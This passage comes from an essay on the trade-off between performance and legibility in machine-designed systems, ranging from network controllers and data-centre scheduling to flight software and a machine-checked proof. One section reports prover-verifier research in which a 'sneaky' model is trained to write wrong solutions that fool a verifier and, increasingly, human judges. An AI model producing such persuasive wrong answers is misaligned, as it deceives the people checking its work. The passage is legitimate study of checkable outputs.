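The single tree did better than Aurora with random loss, but its error was 60% higher when capacity changed. The four trees beat Aurora on both links. However, they came from four specialised networks, while Aurora is one network for all conditions, so specialisation may explain some of their lead. A fairer test would compare the trees with the four networks they came from, using the same classifier for both.

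Another test compared average rewards. Aurora earned 832, a network half its size that imitated it earned 641, and a formula distilled from the smaller network earned 687. Sharan and colleagues take the formula's lead over the smaller network as evidence that formulas generalise better than networks, but the formula still earned 17% less than Aurora. Some of that shortfall came from the intermediate network, so the test does not measure how much a formula distilled directly from Aurora would lose.

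Fairness between senders was left for later work. Distillation copies a controller's behaviour, so a readable version of Aurora could also inherit its trouble sharing a link, but engineers would have a better chance of finding the condition that causes the problem.

### Facebook's three-number rule

The simplest result comes from Facebook's trial on 30 million video streams. The company did not deploy the neural network it had trained. As Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, explain, plots of the network's decisions looked nearly linear, so they replaced it with a formula:

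target data rate = a × predicted bandwidth + b × video in reserve + c.

To find a, b and c, they calculated the network's average choice for each of many random combinations of bandwidth and reserve, then fitted the three numbers by least squares. The video player uses the highest available data rate below the target.

In simulation, the formula's picture quality was 0.6% lower than the network's and its rate of freezing 0.8% higher. At the 95th percentile, which reflects the sessions with the most freezing, the rate was 8.9% higher, a much larger loss than the average shows. With real viewers, the formula still beat the hand-tuned rule Facebook had been using. The trial's 1.6% gain in data rate came from the formula rather than the network, and on slow connections the gain was 5.9%.

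This rule is fully legible. An engineer can say what all three numbers do and predict how changing one would affect the player. An engineer could also have written this kind of rule by hand, so the network's advantage over Facebook's old rule came partly from a better choice of numbers.

A linear rule that Mao and colleagues trained directly, without the network, did worse than the rule Facebook already had. Meng and colleagues also expected directly trained trees to fall short. This may be because training has more ways to reach a good solution in a large network than in a small model. An illegible design can therefore be a useful step towards a legible one, even if engineers discard it afterwards. However, Mao and colleagues note that other methods, such as the one behind the cookie recipes, are more practical for tuning a simple rule with a few numbers. Their directly trained rule may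 have failed mainly because reinforcement learning was a poor way to find it, rather than because a good rule was hard to find.

### Searching only among readable programs

Engineers can avoid converting a machine design into a legible form by searching for a readable program from the start. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this with an evolutionary search in which language models propose changes to a program's source code.

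One of its programs helps Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if its processors are idle. To reduce this waste, AlphaEvolve wrote a function that scores each machine with enough room for a job. If c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory, then

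score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Borg favours machines with high scores. The first two terms raise the score of machines with plenty of room. The last two add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they are not. They therefore lower the score of machines where the job would use a much larger share of one resource than of the other. A job that needs 20% of both the processor capacity and the memory gives a score of −2.4, while one that needs 10% of the processor capacity and 40% of the memory gives −4.75.

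According to *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper on the system, this function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity that would otherwise be wasted. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in May that it had been in use for more than a year. Engineers chose it over a deep reinforcement-learning approach because it performed better and because they could interpret it, debug it and predict its behavior. On that account, they gave up no performance by choosing the legible design over the network they considered. But the white paper gives no figure for the network's performance and no account of how much effort went into it.

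The published code can also mislead readers, because it calls c and m "residuals", a word that normally means what is left over. Anyone who trusted the names would conclude that the function favours machines the job would nearly fill, when it does the opposite.

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an open-source version of AlphaEvolve on 11 problems in computer systems. Its programs beat the human baseline on nine, matched it on one and did worse on one. Most searches took a few hours and cost less than $20.

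One problem was how to run a job cheaply before a deadline. Cloud companies rent out spare machines at a discount of 60% to 90%, but can take them back at any time, and each restart wastes time. The best published human-designed policy compares the job's progress with an even schedule and uses any machine it can get when the job is behind, so it can waste time on spare machines that are soon taken back. The evolved policy tracks how stable the spare machines have been lately. If they look unreliable and the job has time to spare, it waits. This increased savings by 7% on average and by up to 16.7%.

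The Berkeley researchers report that they readily understood every program in their case studies. They had designed the tests and knew the problems well, so other engineers might find the programs harder to understand. The published listing of the evolved policy is nearly twice as long as the human one and uses several functions whose code it omits. The researchers expect future searches to change many parts of a system at once, and say that keeping such code interpretable is an important open problem.

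The size of some gains depends on the baseline. On a problem of sharing work between graphics processors, an open-source program took 540 milliseconds and an unpublished human-written version from a leading AI laboratory took 19.6. The evolved program was five times as fast as the laboratory's version according to the paper's text, but only twice as fast according to its summary table. If Cheng and colleagues had compared it only with the open-source program, the search would have been credited with a 28-fold improvement that people had already made.

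*Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes PolicySmith, a system that writes rules for caches, which keep frequently requested data in fast memory. A small language model writes a function that gives each item a priority, and the cache deletes the lowest-priority item. Each search tested 500 functions on one recording of requests. The eight winning functions each matched or beat all 14 existing methods on the recording used to select them. Averaged over all the recordings in each collection, however, an older human-designed rule called GDSF came first, and the best of PolicySmith's rules came second.

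These results suggest that engineers had not yet found the best readable designs, so part of a typical gap between machine and human designs is unrelated to legibility. They do not show how much an unrestricted search would gain, because most of the comparisons did not include a neural network. Borg is the exception, but the figure for that comparison, which would be very informative, is missing. In July, Beyer (2026) announced that AlphaEvolve was commercially available to all Google Cloud customers and described its output as human-readable.

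### Rewarding answers that others can check

A third approach rewards legibility while a model is training. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, the source of the 60% and 80% accuracy figures for school mathematics, a large language model called the prover writes solutions and a smaller one, the verifier, judges them. Training alternates between the two:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using examples from earlier rounds.
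2. The prover receives a random instruction to be "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for wrong solutions that convince it.

Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if the verifier accepts correct work and a similar model cannot fool it with incorrect work. The sneaky role, in which a model tries to fool the verifier, keeps the verifier from accepting a solution just because it looks tidy.

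Training on correctness alone produced solutions that people found hard to judge in a limited time. When the verifier was added, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, although no people took part in it. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose errors grew subtler. The same process can therefore teach a model to write wrong answers that convince people.

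The loss of 20 percentage points is large compared with the losses from distillation, but it comes from making the model's solutions easier to check, which leaves the model itself just as hard to understand. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a solution that others can check from an explanation of how the model reached it, and note that either is possible without the other.

The loss shrank in later rounds of training, and Kim and Lee almost eliminated a similar loss by having a second model rewrite finished solutions. Metis and Facebook also found a good solution first and made it readable afterwards. This limited evidence suggests that less is lost by making a solution readable after finding it than by doing both at once, at least when the solution is simple enough to rewrite. AlphaZero's chess ideas were too complex for that, since the researchers who taught them to grandmasters found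 them hard even to name.

### Short code without a reason

Code can be short and still have no reason behind it. PolicySmith's published function gives an item 20 points for each past request, then subtracts the time since the last request divided by 300 and the item's size divided by 500. Further lines add or subtract 40, 30, 25 or 10 points depending on other conditions. An engineer can calculate that one extra request offsets 6,000 units of time or 10,000 units of size, but not why those ratios work well. One line even appears to compare the time of day of an item's last request with a length of time, which has no obvious meaning. PolicySmith selected the function because it scored well, much as an automated search can select a strangely bent antenna wire.

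Human designs contain unexplained numbers too. CUBIC cuts its window to 70%, and Stockfish's developers kept whichever weights won more games. Those designs are legible because engineers know what each number controls and which way to change it. The same is true of most of Dwivedula and colleagues' function, since anyone can see that it protects popular, recent and small items. An engineer who doubts a line can delete it and run the test again. An engineer could test a neural network on any number of examples, but a formula shows how the cache will rank whole classes of items.

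That reply works better for predicting what a program will do than how well it will do it. Nobody can tell from the 6,000 or the 10,000 how many requests the cache will miss next month, when people may ask for different files. A plausible explanation of a program can also be wrong. The Berkeley researchers' account of why waiting saves money makes sense and suggests when waiting would stop helping, but the best way to confirm it would be to remove the waiting and see whether the savings disappear.

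### An experiment to measure the loss

The small losses so far come from favourable cases. Engineers can name all 25 of Pensieve's inputs and both inputs to Facebook's formula. The networks that Metis converted had fewer than ten layers, and Meng and colleagues say that a decision tree cannot faithfully copy a network with internal memory. They do not know whether the method would work for much larger networks.

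A better experiment would give several teams the same task, such as choosing video quality, with the same data and computing time. One team would train the best controller it could, without restrictions. Others would distil that controller into decision trees of different sizes, search directly for short programs, or study the controller and write a rule by hand.

Engineers who had not worked on any of the designs would then try to explain each part and predict what would happen if someone removed it or changed the network conditions. A design would count as legible only if their predictions met a standard set in advance. The loss would be the difference in performance between the best controller overall and the best legible one.

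The test should include conditions that no team trained on, because these can reverse the result. *ReForge* (2026) compares three learned video controllers with two that are not learned. A learned controller came first on all five sets of network recordings that resembled its training data, but on only one of the four sets that did not. Results for the worst sessions should also be reported separately, because Facebook's formula lost far more in those sessions than on average.

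Plotting performance against the number of leaves in the tree would show how to interpret Metis's results. If a 20-leaf tree that engineers can explain does nearly as well as the 200-leaf one, making Pensieve legible loses at most a few per cent of the best known performance. If performance drops sharply as the tree shrinks, the reported loss of 0.6% applies only to a tree that may be too large for anyone to understand.

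## Must understanding come before deployment, or can it follow?

Facebook could deploy a three-number formula in place of its neural network, but engineers often have no such substitute. Their design passes its tests and would benefit users now, but nobody can explain why it works. They can hold it back until someone can, or use it and look for the explanation later.

### Michie's argument for understanding first

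Donald Michie, a machine learning pioneer at the University of Edinburgh, held that a machine in a dangerous job should work only in ways its operators can follow. Part of his evidence came from chess. The computer scientist Ross Quinlan wanted a program to recognise endings with a king and rook against a king and knight in which the rook's side can force checkmate or the capture of the knight within two of its own moves. According to Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Quinlan took months to write his best program by hand. A learning procedure, using 49 features that Quinlan had chosen, then produced an equally accurate program from 715 example positions in 34 seconds. The learned program also ran five times faster.

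Researchers usually count decision trees as readable, yet a chess master found this one "completely opaque". It had 177 nodes, 84 of them tests, and fewer than half as many leaves as the 200-leaf tree that Meng and colleagues extracted from Pensieve. That is a reason to doubt that engineers could explain Pensieve's tree as a whole.

Michie accepted black boxes in some applications, but not for controlling nuclear power stations or in the US system that warns of a nuclear attack. An operator who cannot follow a control program has little basis for deciding when to overrule it. His group had spent two years studying control software for the European Economic Community and found that some hand-written programs were already too opaque to be safe. He feared that cheap machine-made code would add to the problem.

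Michie called the range of programs that people can follow the "human window". *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes it as a balance between storage and computation that suits human understanding. A chess tablebase falls outside the window because it holds too many positions to remember. A program that examines millions of lines of play falls outside at the other end, because nobody can follow that many steps.

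Staying inside the window did not always mean accepting worse results. In the 1970s, researchers in Illinois gave a learning program 307 cases of soybean disease with confirmed diagnoses. On 376 new cases, its rules were right more than 99% of the time. Rules that the researchers wrote with Barry Jacobsen, a specialist in soybean diseases, were right 83% of the time, and 93% after he revised them. Jacobsen then adopted the program's rules in his own work. For larger problems, Michie recommended splitting the task into parts and learning a small rule for each. One thunderstorm forecaster built this way, with 30 single-rule modules, compared favourably with the US national forecasting centre on a number of test cases.

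The soybean and storm problems are modest, and experts had already chosen useful measurements for both. These examples show that readable rules can win, but not that they would win at controlling a power station.

Michie later proposed a stricter test of whether people understand what a machine has learned. He called a learning program "ultra-strong" only if it could teach its results to people and measurably improve their performance, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports trials of this kind. People given machine-learned rules within certain limits of complexity did significantly better than people who learned alone, but those given rules beyond the limits did significantly worse. A company that published an overly complex explanation before deployment could therefore leave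 its operators worse off than if it had published none.

In *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*, Muggleton and Michie (1996) warned of "severe breakdowns" as society came to depend on opaque networked software. They proposed building programs in two layers. A readable upper layer would describe the program's knowledge and goals in a form users could question while it ran. A lower layer would carry out the computation efficiently and would not have to be fully readable. This helps only if the upper layer describes the lower one correctly. Orca's readable CUBIC layer, for example, was a poor guide to Orca's behavior.

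### London's argument for testing first

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never met a standard like Michie's and that patients would suffer if doctors tried to impose it on machine learning. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. London cites Aristotle's remark that healers with experience but no theory often do better than people who know only the theory.

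Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes as much of the breast as possible, because their theory of cancer implied that it would prevent recurrence. Clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene, a substance related to vitamin A, when people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses developed more cancer than the comparison group. London concludes that a good trial is often more reliable than the theory behind the treatment. He calls it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler models across the board without evidence that some other benefit makes up for their lower accuracy.

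London would still restrict how hospitals use unexplained systems. Regulators would approve each one for a specific task, as they approve a drug for a specific condition. Developers would look for the conditions in which a system becomes inaccurate, compare it with normal care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about, and keep checking it as medical practice changes.

One case tests this position. Rich Caruana and colleagues trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The most accurate, a neural network, rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was correct for the hospitals in the data, because doctors there sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. But if a hospital had used the network to decide who could safely go home, some asthma patients might have died as a result. Caruana's team chose a less accurate model that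 they could read and correct.

London replies that the network predicted the risk of death given the usual treatment, which was not what the hospital needed to know, and that a trial of the actual decision would have exposed the mismatch. That is true, but the team noticed the problem because a readable set of rules trained on the same data showed it plainly. More testing on the same hospitals' records would not have revealed it. Reading the rules was also much cheaper than a trial and endangered nobody.

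London's argument applies to fields where people know little about the causes at work. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where an engineer can calculate the load on a bridge and explain each beam. Antenna and radio chip design are closer to structural engineering, since engineers have accurate equations for them. Congestion control is closer to medicine, because nobody has an accurate model of the whole internet.

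Some ethicists reply to London that the benefit of a medical system depends on what doctors and patients do with its output, so a slightly less accurate system that doctors can interpret may save more lives. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. A doctor who can compare a system's answer with other evidence has some protection against its errors.

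### Zittrain's intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain agrees with London about the individual case. He writes in *Intellectual Debt* that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. The official information for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, lists its mechanism as unknown. Zittrain worries about what happens when many such cases accumulate. He compares a discovery that works before anyone can explain it to a loan, which researchers may repay quickly, after a century or never.

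Understanding that follows deployment can be partial at first. Zittrain dates the discovery of aspirin to 1897 and its explanation to 1995, but the pharmacologist John Vane had shown in 1971 that aspirin blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation. Later work explained how it does so at the molecular level. Vane's partial explanation was already enough to guide the search for similar drugs.

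The danger of accumulation comes from interactions. Among n medicines there are

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs, which makes 45 pairs for ten medicines and 4,950 for a hundred. If a harmful effect can depend on any combination, the number of combinations is 2ⁿ − n − 1, or more than a million for only twenty medicines. Nobody can test them all. A pharmacologist who knows that the same liver enzyme breaks down two drugs can predict that one may raise the level of the other. Without such knowledge, Zittrain writes, people discover interactions after the drugs reach the market and patients come to harm.

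He expects the same to happen when learned systems feed on each other's output, and illustrates it with two booksellers on Amazon. One seller's program set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other's set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Each full round therefore multiplied the prices by

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268.

A price that started at $50 would take 44 rounds to pass the $1.7 million that one seller eventually asked for a used book about flies.

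The example illustrates interaction well, but it is a weaker argument for explaining each system first, because both pricing rules were fully understandable. The sellers had never looked at the two together. Because the rules were so easy to understand, the biologist Michael Eisen could diagnose the problem quickly, working out both rules from a few days of prices. If two neural networks had set the prices, he might have seen them rise without finding out why.

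Zittrain wants a public "balance sheet" that records where people rely on unexplained answers, rather than a ban. Copies of important data and algorithms would be held in trust so that researchers can study them. An unexplained medical recommendation needs this attention, unlike an unexplained pizza recipe. His proposal would let understanding follow deployment, as long as somebody keeps track of what is not yet understood.

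### Flight software and the CompCert compiler

Engineers have measured what flight control software loses when it must be legible before deployment. Since the A320, Airbus has used computers to pass a pilot's commands to the control surfaces. An error in this software could bring down the aircraft, so it falls under the strictest level of DO-178, the aviation industry's standard. Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues explain how the standard shapes the code in *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software*.

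Engineers draw the control laws as diagrams of standard symbols, such as additions, filters and delays. One program translates the diagrams into the language C, and a compiler turns the C into machine instructions. The compiler might add instructions, such as a check on the size of a list, that no test of the source code would cover. The engineers must therefore trace the machine instructions back to the source, and find and test any they can't trace.

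Airbus buys its compiler from another company and cannot inspect how it works. Checking all the machine code by hand would be far too slow, because the team may have to produce and verify a million-line program in a few days. Airbus therefore turned off all the compiler's optimizations, so that each symbol produces one of a few fixed patterns of instructions. Engineers test every pattern once, and a tool confirms that the finished program contains only tested patterns.

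This makes the program slower. To add two numbers, the unoptimized code takes four instructions to load both from memory, add them and store the result. The code for the next symbol often loads that result straight back. An optimizing compiler keeps the numbers in the processor's registers, so only the addition remains.

CompCert is a compiler with a computer-checked proof that its machine code behaves as the C source prescribes. Bedin França and colleagues compiled about 2,500 files from a realistic prototype in several ways and compared the worst-case running times. The worst-case running time is a calculated upper limit on how long the code can take, and it matters more than the average in a system that must always respond in time. The table shows the change from Airbus's unoptimized code.

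| Compiler | Worst-case time | Code size | Memory reads | Memory writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | −12.0% | −25.7% | −76.4% | −65.1% |
| Usual compiler, fully optimized | −18.4% | −38.2% | −81.8% | −76.6% |
| Usual compiler, optimized except for its use of registers | −0.5% | +0.8% | +19.9% | +23.4% |

Fully traceable code had a worst-case time about 23% longer than the fastest version tested. CompCert removed about two-thirds of that difference. The rest remained because its developers had included only basic optimizations, each of which they had to prove correct.

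Nearly all of the gain came from better use of registers, which compiler engineers understand well. Airbus gave up the speed because nobody could check the results of that technique across a whole program in the time available. The 23% therefore measures the speed lost to one way of checking code, and is little help in estimating how much better an inexplicable program might be.

In a second trial, Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues compiled about 3,600 files, equivalent to a whole flight control program (*Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, 2012). Worst-case running time fell by an average of 10.6% per task, and code size fell by 13.8%. The parts with the longest running times improved by only 3.8%, largely because they spend much of their time waiting for other hardware.

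The second trial also tested replacing some of the inspection with a proof. Programmers marked the start and end of each symbol in the source. The marks add no instructions to the finished program, but CompCert's proof treats them as if they printed the symbol's inputs and results. The proof therefore guarantees that the machine code goes through the symbols in the same order and with the same values as the source. Engineers could then test one version of a symbol and apply the result to all the others, however differently the compiler had arranged them. The marks also gave the timing tool the locations of certain values, which engineers had previously worked out by studying the patterns.

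In 2012 Airbus was still working out how to satisfy the certification authorities. Others later used the same approach. Nürnberger, Hochstrasser and Holzapfel, at the Technical University of Munich, used a formally verified compiler to speed up other flight control software. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) described how the engine maker MTU qualified CompCert for software that controls emergency generators in nuclear power stations, close to one of the settings that had worried Michie. The result resembles Michie's two layers, with an added proof that the lower layer does what the upper one specifies. People still have to understand the diagrams and the C code.

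### Aviation guidance and the EU AI Act

A trained neural network breaks this chain, because engineers cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out an alternative in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that it will perform well on new inputs. They must also give users explanations suited to their jobs. If developers cannot explain the system's inner workings well enough, EASA expects other protection, such as a monitor or a conventional backup. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI, building on this guidance.

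The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), a nonbinding plan, recommends gaining experience with low-risk uses first. It also separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to change. Engineers can test a fixed system knowing that the same system will fly, but their evidence about a system that keeps learning can go out of date.

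Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Article 14 requires human oversight. Neither article requires anyone to know what each part of a neural network is for, so a provider could comply even if nobody can fully explain the system's design.

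These duties do not yet apply because the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review (2026). They will begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Aircraft remain mainly under aviation law, which has to take the Act's requirements into account.

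### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics now has an extreme case of certification before comprehension. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that begins

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and that mathematicians extend to complex numbers. It states that, apart from a known set at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every value of s at which the function is zero has a real part of exactly ½. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread.

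Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version came out five days after the release, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it by computer. The proof also covers a more general hypothesis about related functions.

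Someone reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 16 years to finish the original proof and less than a month to finish the shorter one. Reading every line does not guarantee understanding, but the shorter version at least makes it practical to look for the main ideas. Alpöge had guided the approach and so understood some of it from the start, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge as recalling that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The computer checks establish that every step follows, but not how much of the argument mathematicians can now explain or reuse.

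People can rely on the theorem in the meantime. In 1976, for example, the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be correct only if the generalized hypothesis was true. The guarantee now holds, even if no one who uses the test has read the proof.

The usual reasons for demanding an explanation before use hardly apply to a proof, because it cannot overheat, age or be used on an unfamiliar network. For a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, users need to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement, which is only a few lines long, matches the hypothesis. A proof about flight software gives less complete assurance, because its value also depends on whether the specification covers everything the aircraft needs.

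### When each order is cheaper

Suppose a design would bring a benefit of B for each month in use, and that understanding it would take T months. Let p be the chance that it has a harmful fault which study would have revealed, and D the damage the fault would do before someone stopped it. Ignoring the cost of the study itself, using the design first is cheaper on average if

B × T > p × D.

If a design yields a benefit of $100,000 a month, studying it first for six months forgoes $600,000. With a 2% chance of such a fault, waiting is worthwhile only if the damage would exceed $30 million.

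**Reversibility.** D is small if engineers can quickly notice a fault and undo the change. YouTube's learned rule for clearing fast memory can at worst make a server fetch a piece of video again. NASA could not bring its antenna back from orbit for repair, so it had to find any faults before launch.

Good tests reduce p. AlphaDev's routine for sorting five numbers was tested on every possible order and passed, so an explanation could add almost nothing about its correctness. Nobody can test the effects of ten years' ageing in an afternoon, so even the partial analysis of Thompson's circuit in 1999 was useful, because it ruled out one kind of slow failure.

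The more people use a design, the more damage the same fault can do. Wide use also makes a change harder to undo, since other programs may come to rely on the design's quirks. Engineers can avoid much of this by working out how a component works while few people use it, or by limiting its spread until they have. Drug trials similarly start with small groups of patients before moving to large ones.

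The formula leaves out what people learn by using a design, which favours early deployment, and the chance that nobody will go back to explain the design once it works, which favours waiting. It also requires a value for p, which engineers don't know for an unexplained design and can estimate only from what happened to similar designs.

### Failure records that would settle the dispute

Medicine could supply the first large comparison. Drug labels record whether regulators knew a drug's mechanism when they approved it, and public records show which drugs later received serious safety warnings or left the market. Researchers could match drugs by disease, year and number of patients, then compare those with a known mechanism to those without. Similar records after equally good trials would support London's view, while a higher rate of unexpected harm among the unexplained drugs would support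 Michie's.

Engineering has no equivalent register. A useful one would list each design's hours in service, what its engineers could explain beforehand, every failure and near miss, and how long it took to find and fix the cause. Independent engineers would also judge whether an explanation available before deployment would have predicted the failure. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but incident reports alone do not give a failure rate, because they leave out the systems that worked.

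Companies tend to use unexplained designs where mistakes do little harm, so a simple count of failures from such a register could make those designs look safer than they are. Comparisons should therefore be between designs that do the same task, such as learned and hand-written controllers on similar networks. To test Zittrain's claim, researchers would also need to know which systems exchange data. If he is right, failures should rise faster than the number of unexplained systems in use, and many failures should start where two systems exchange data.
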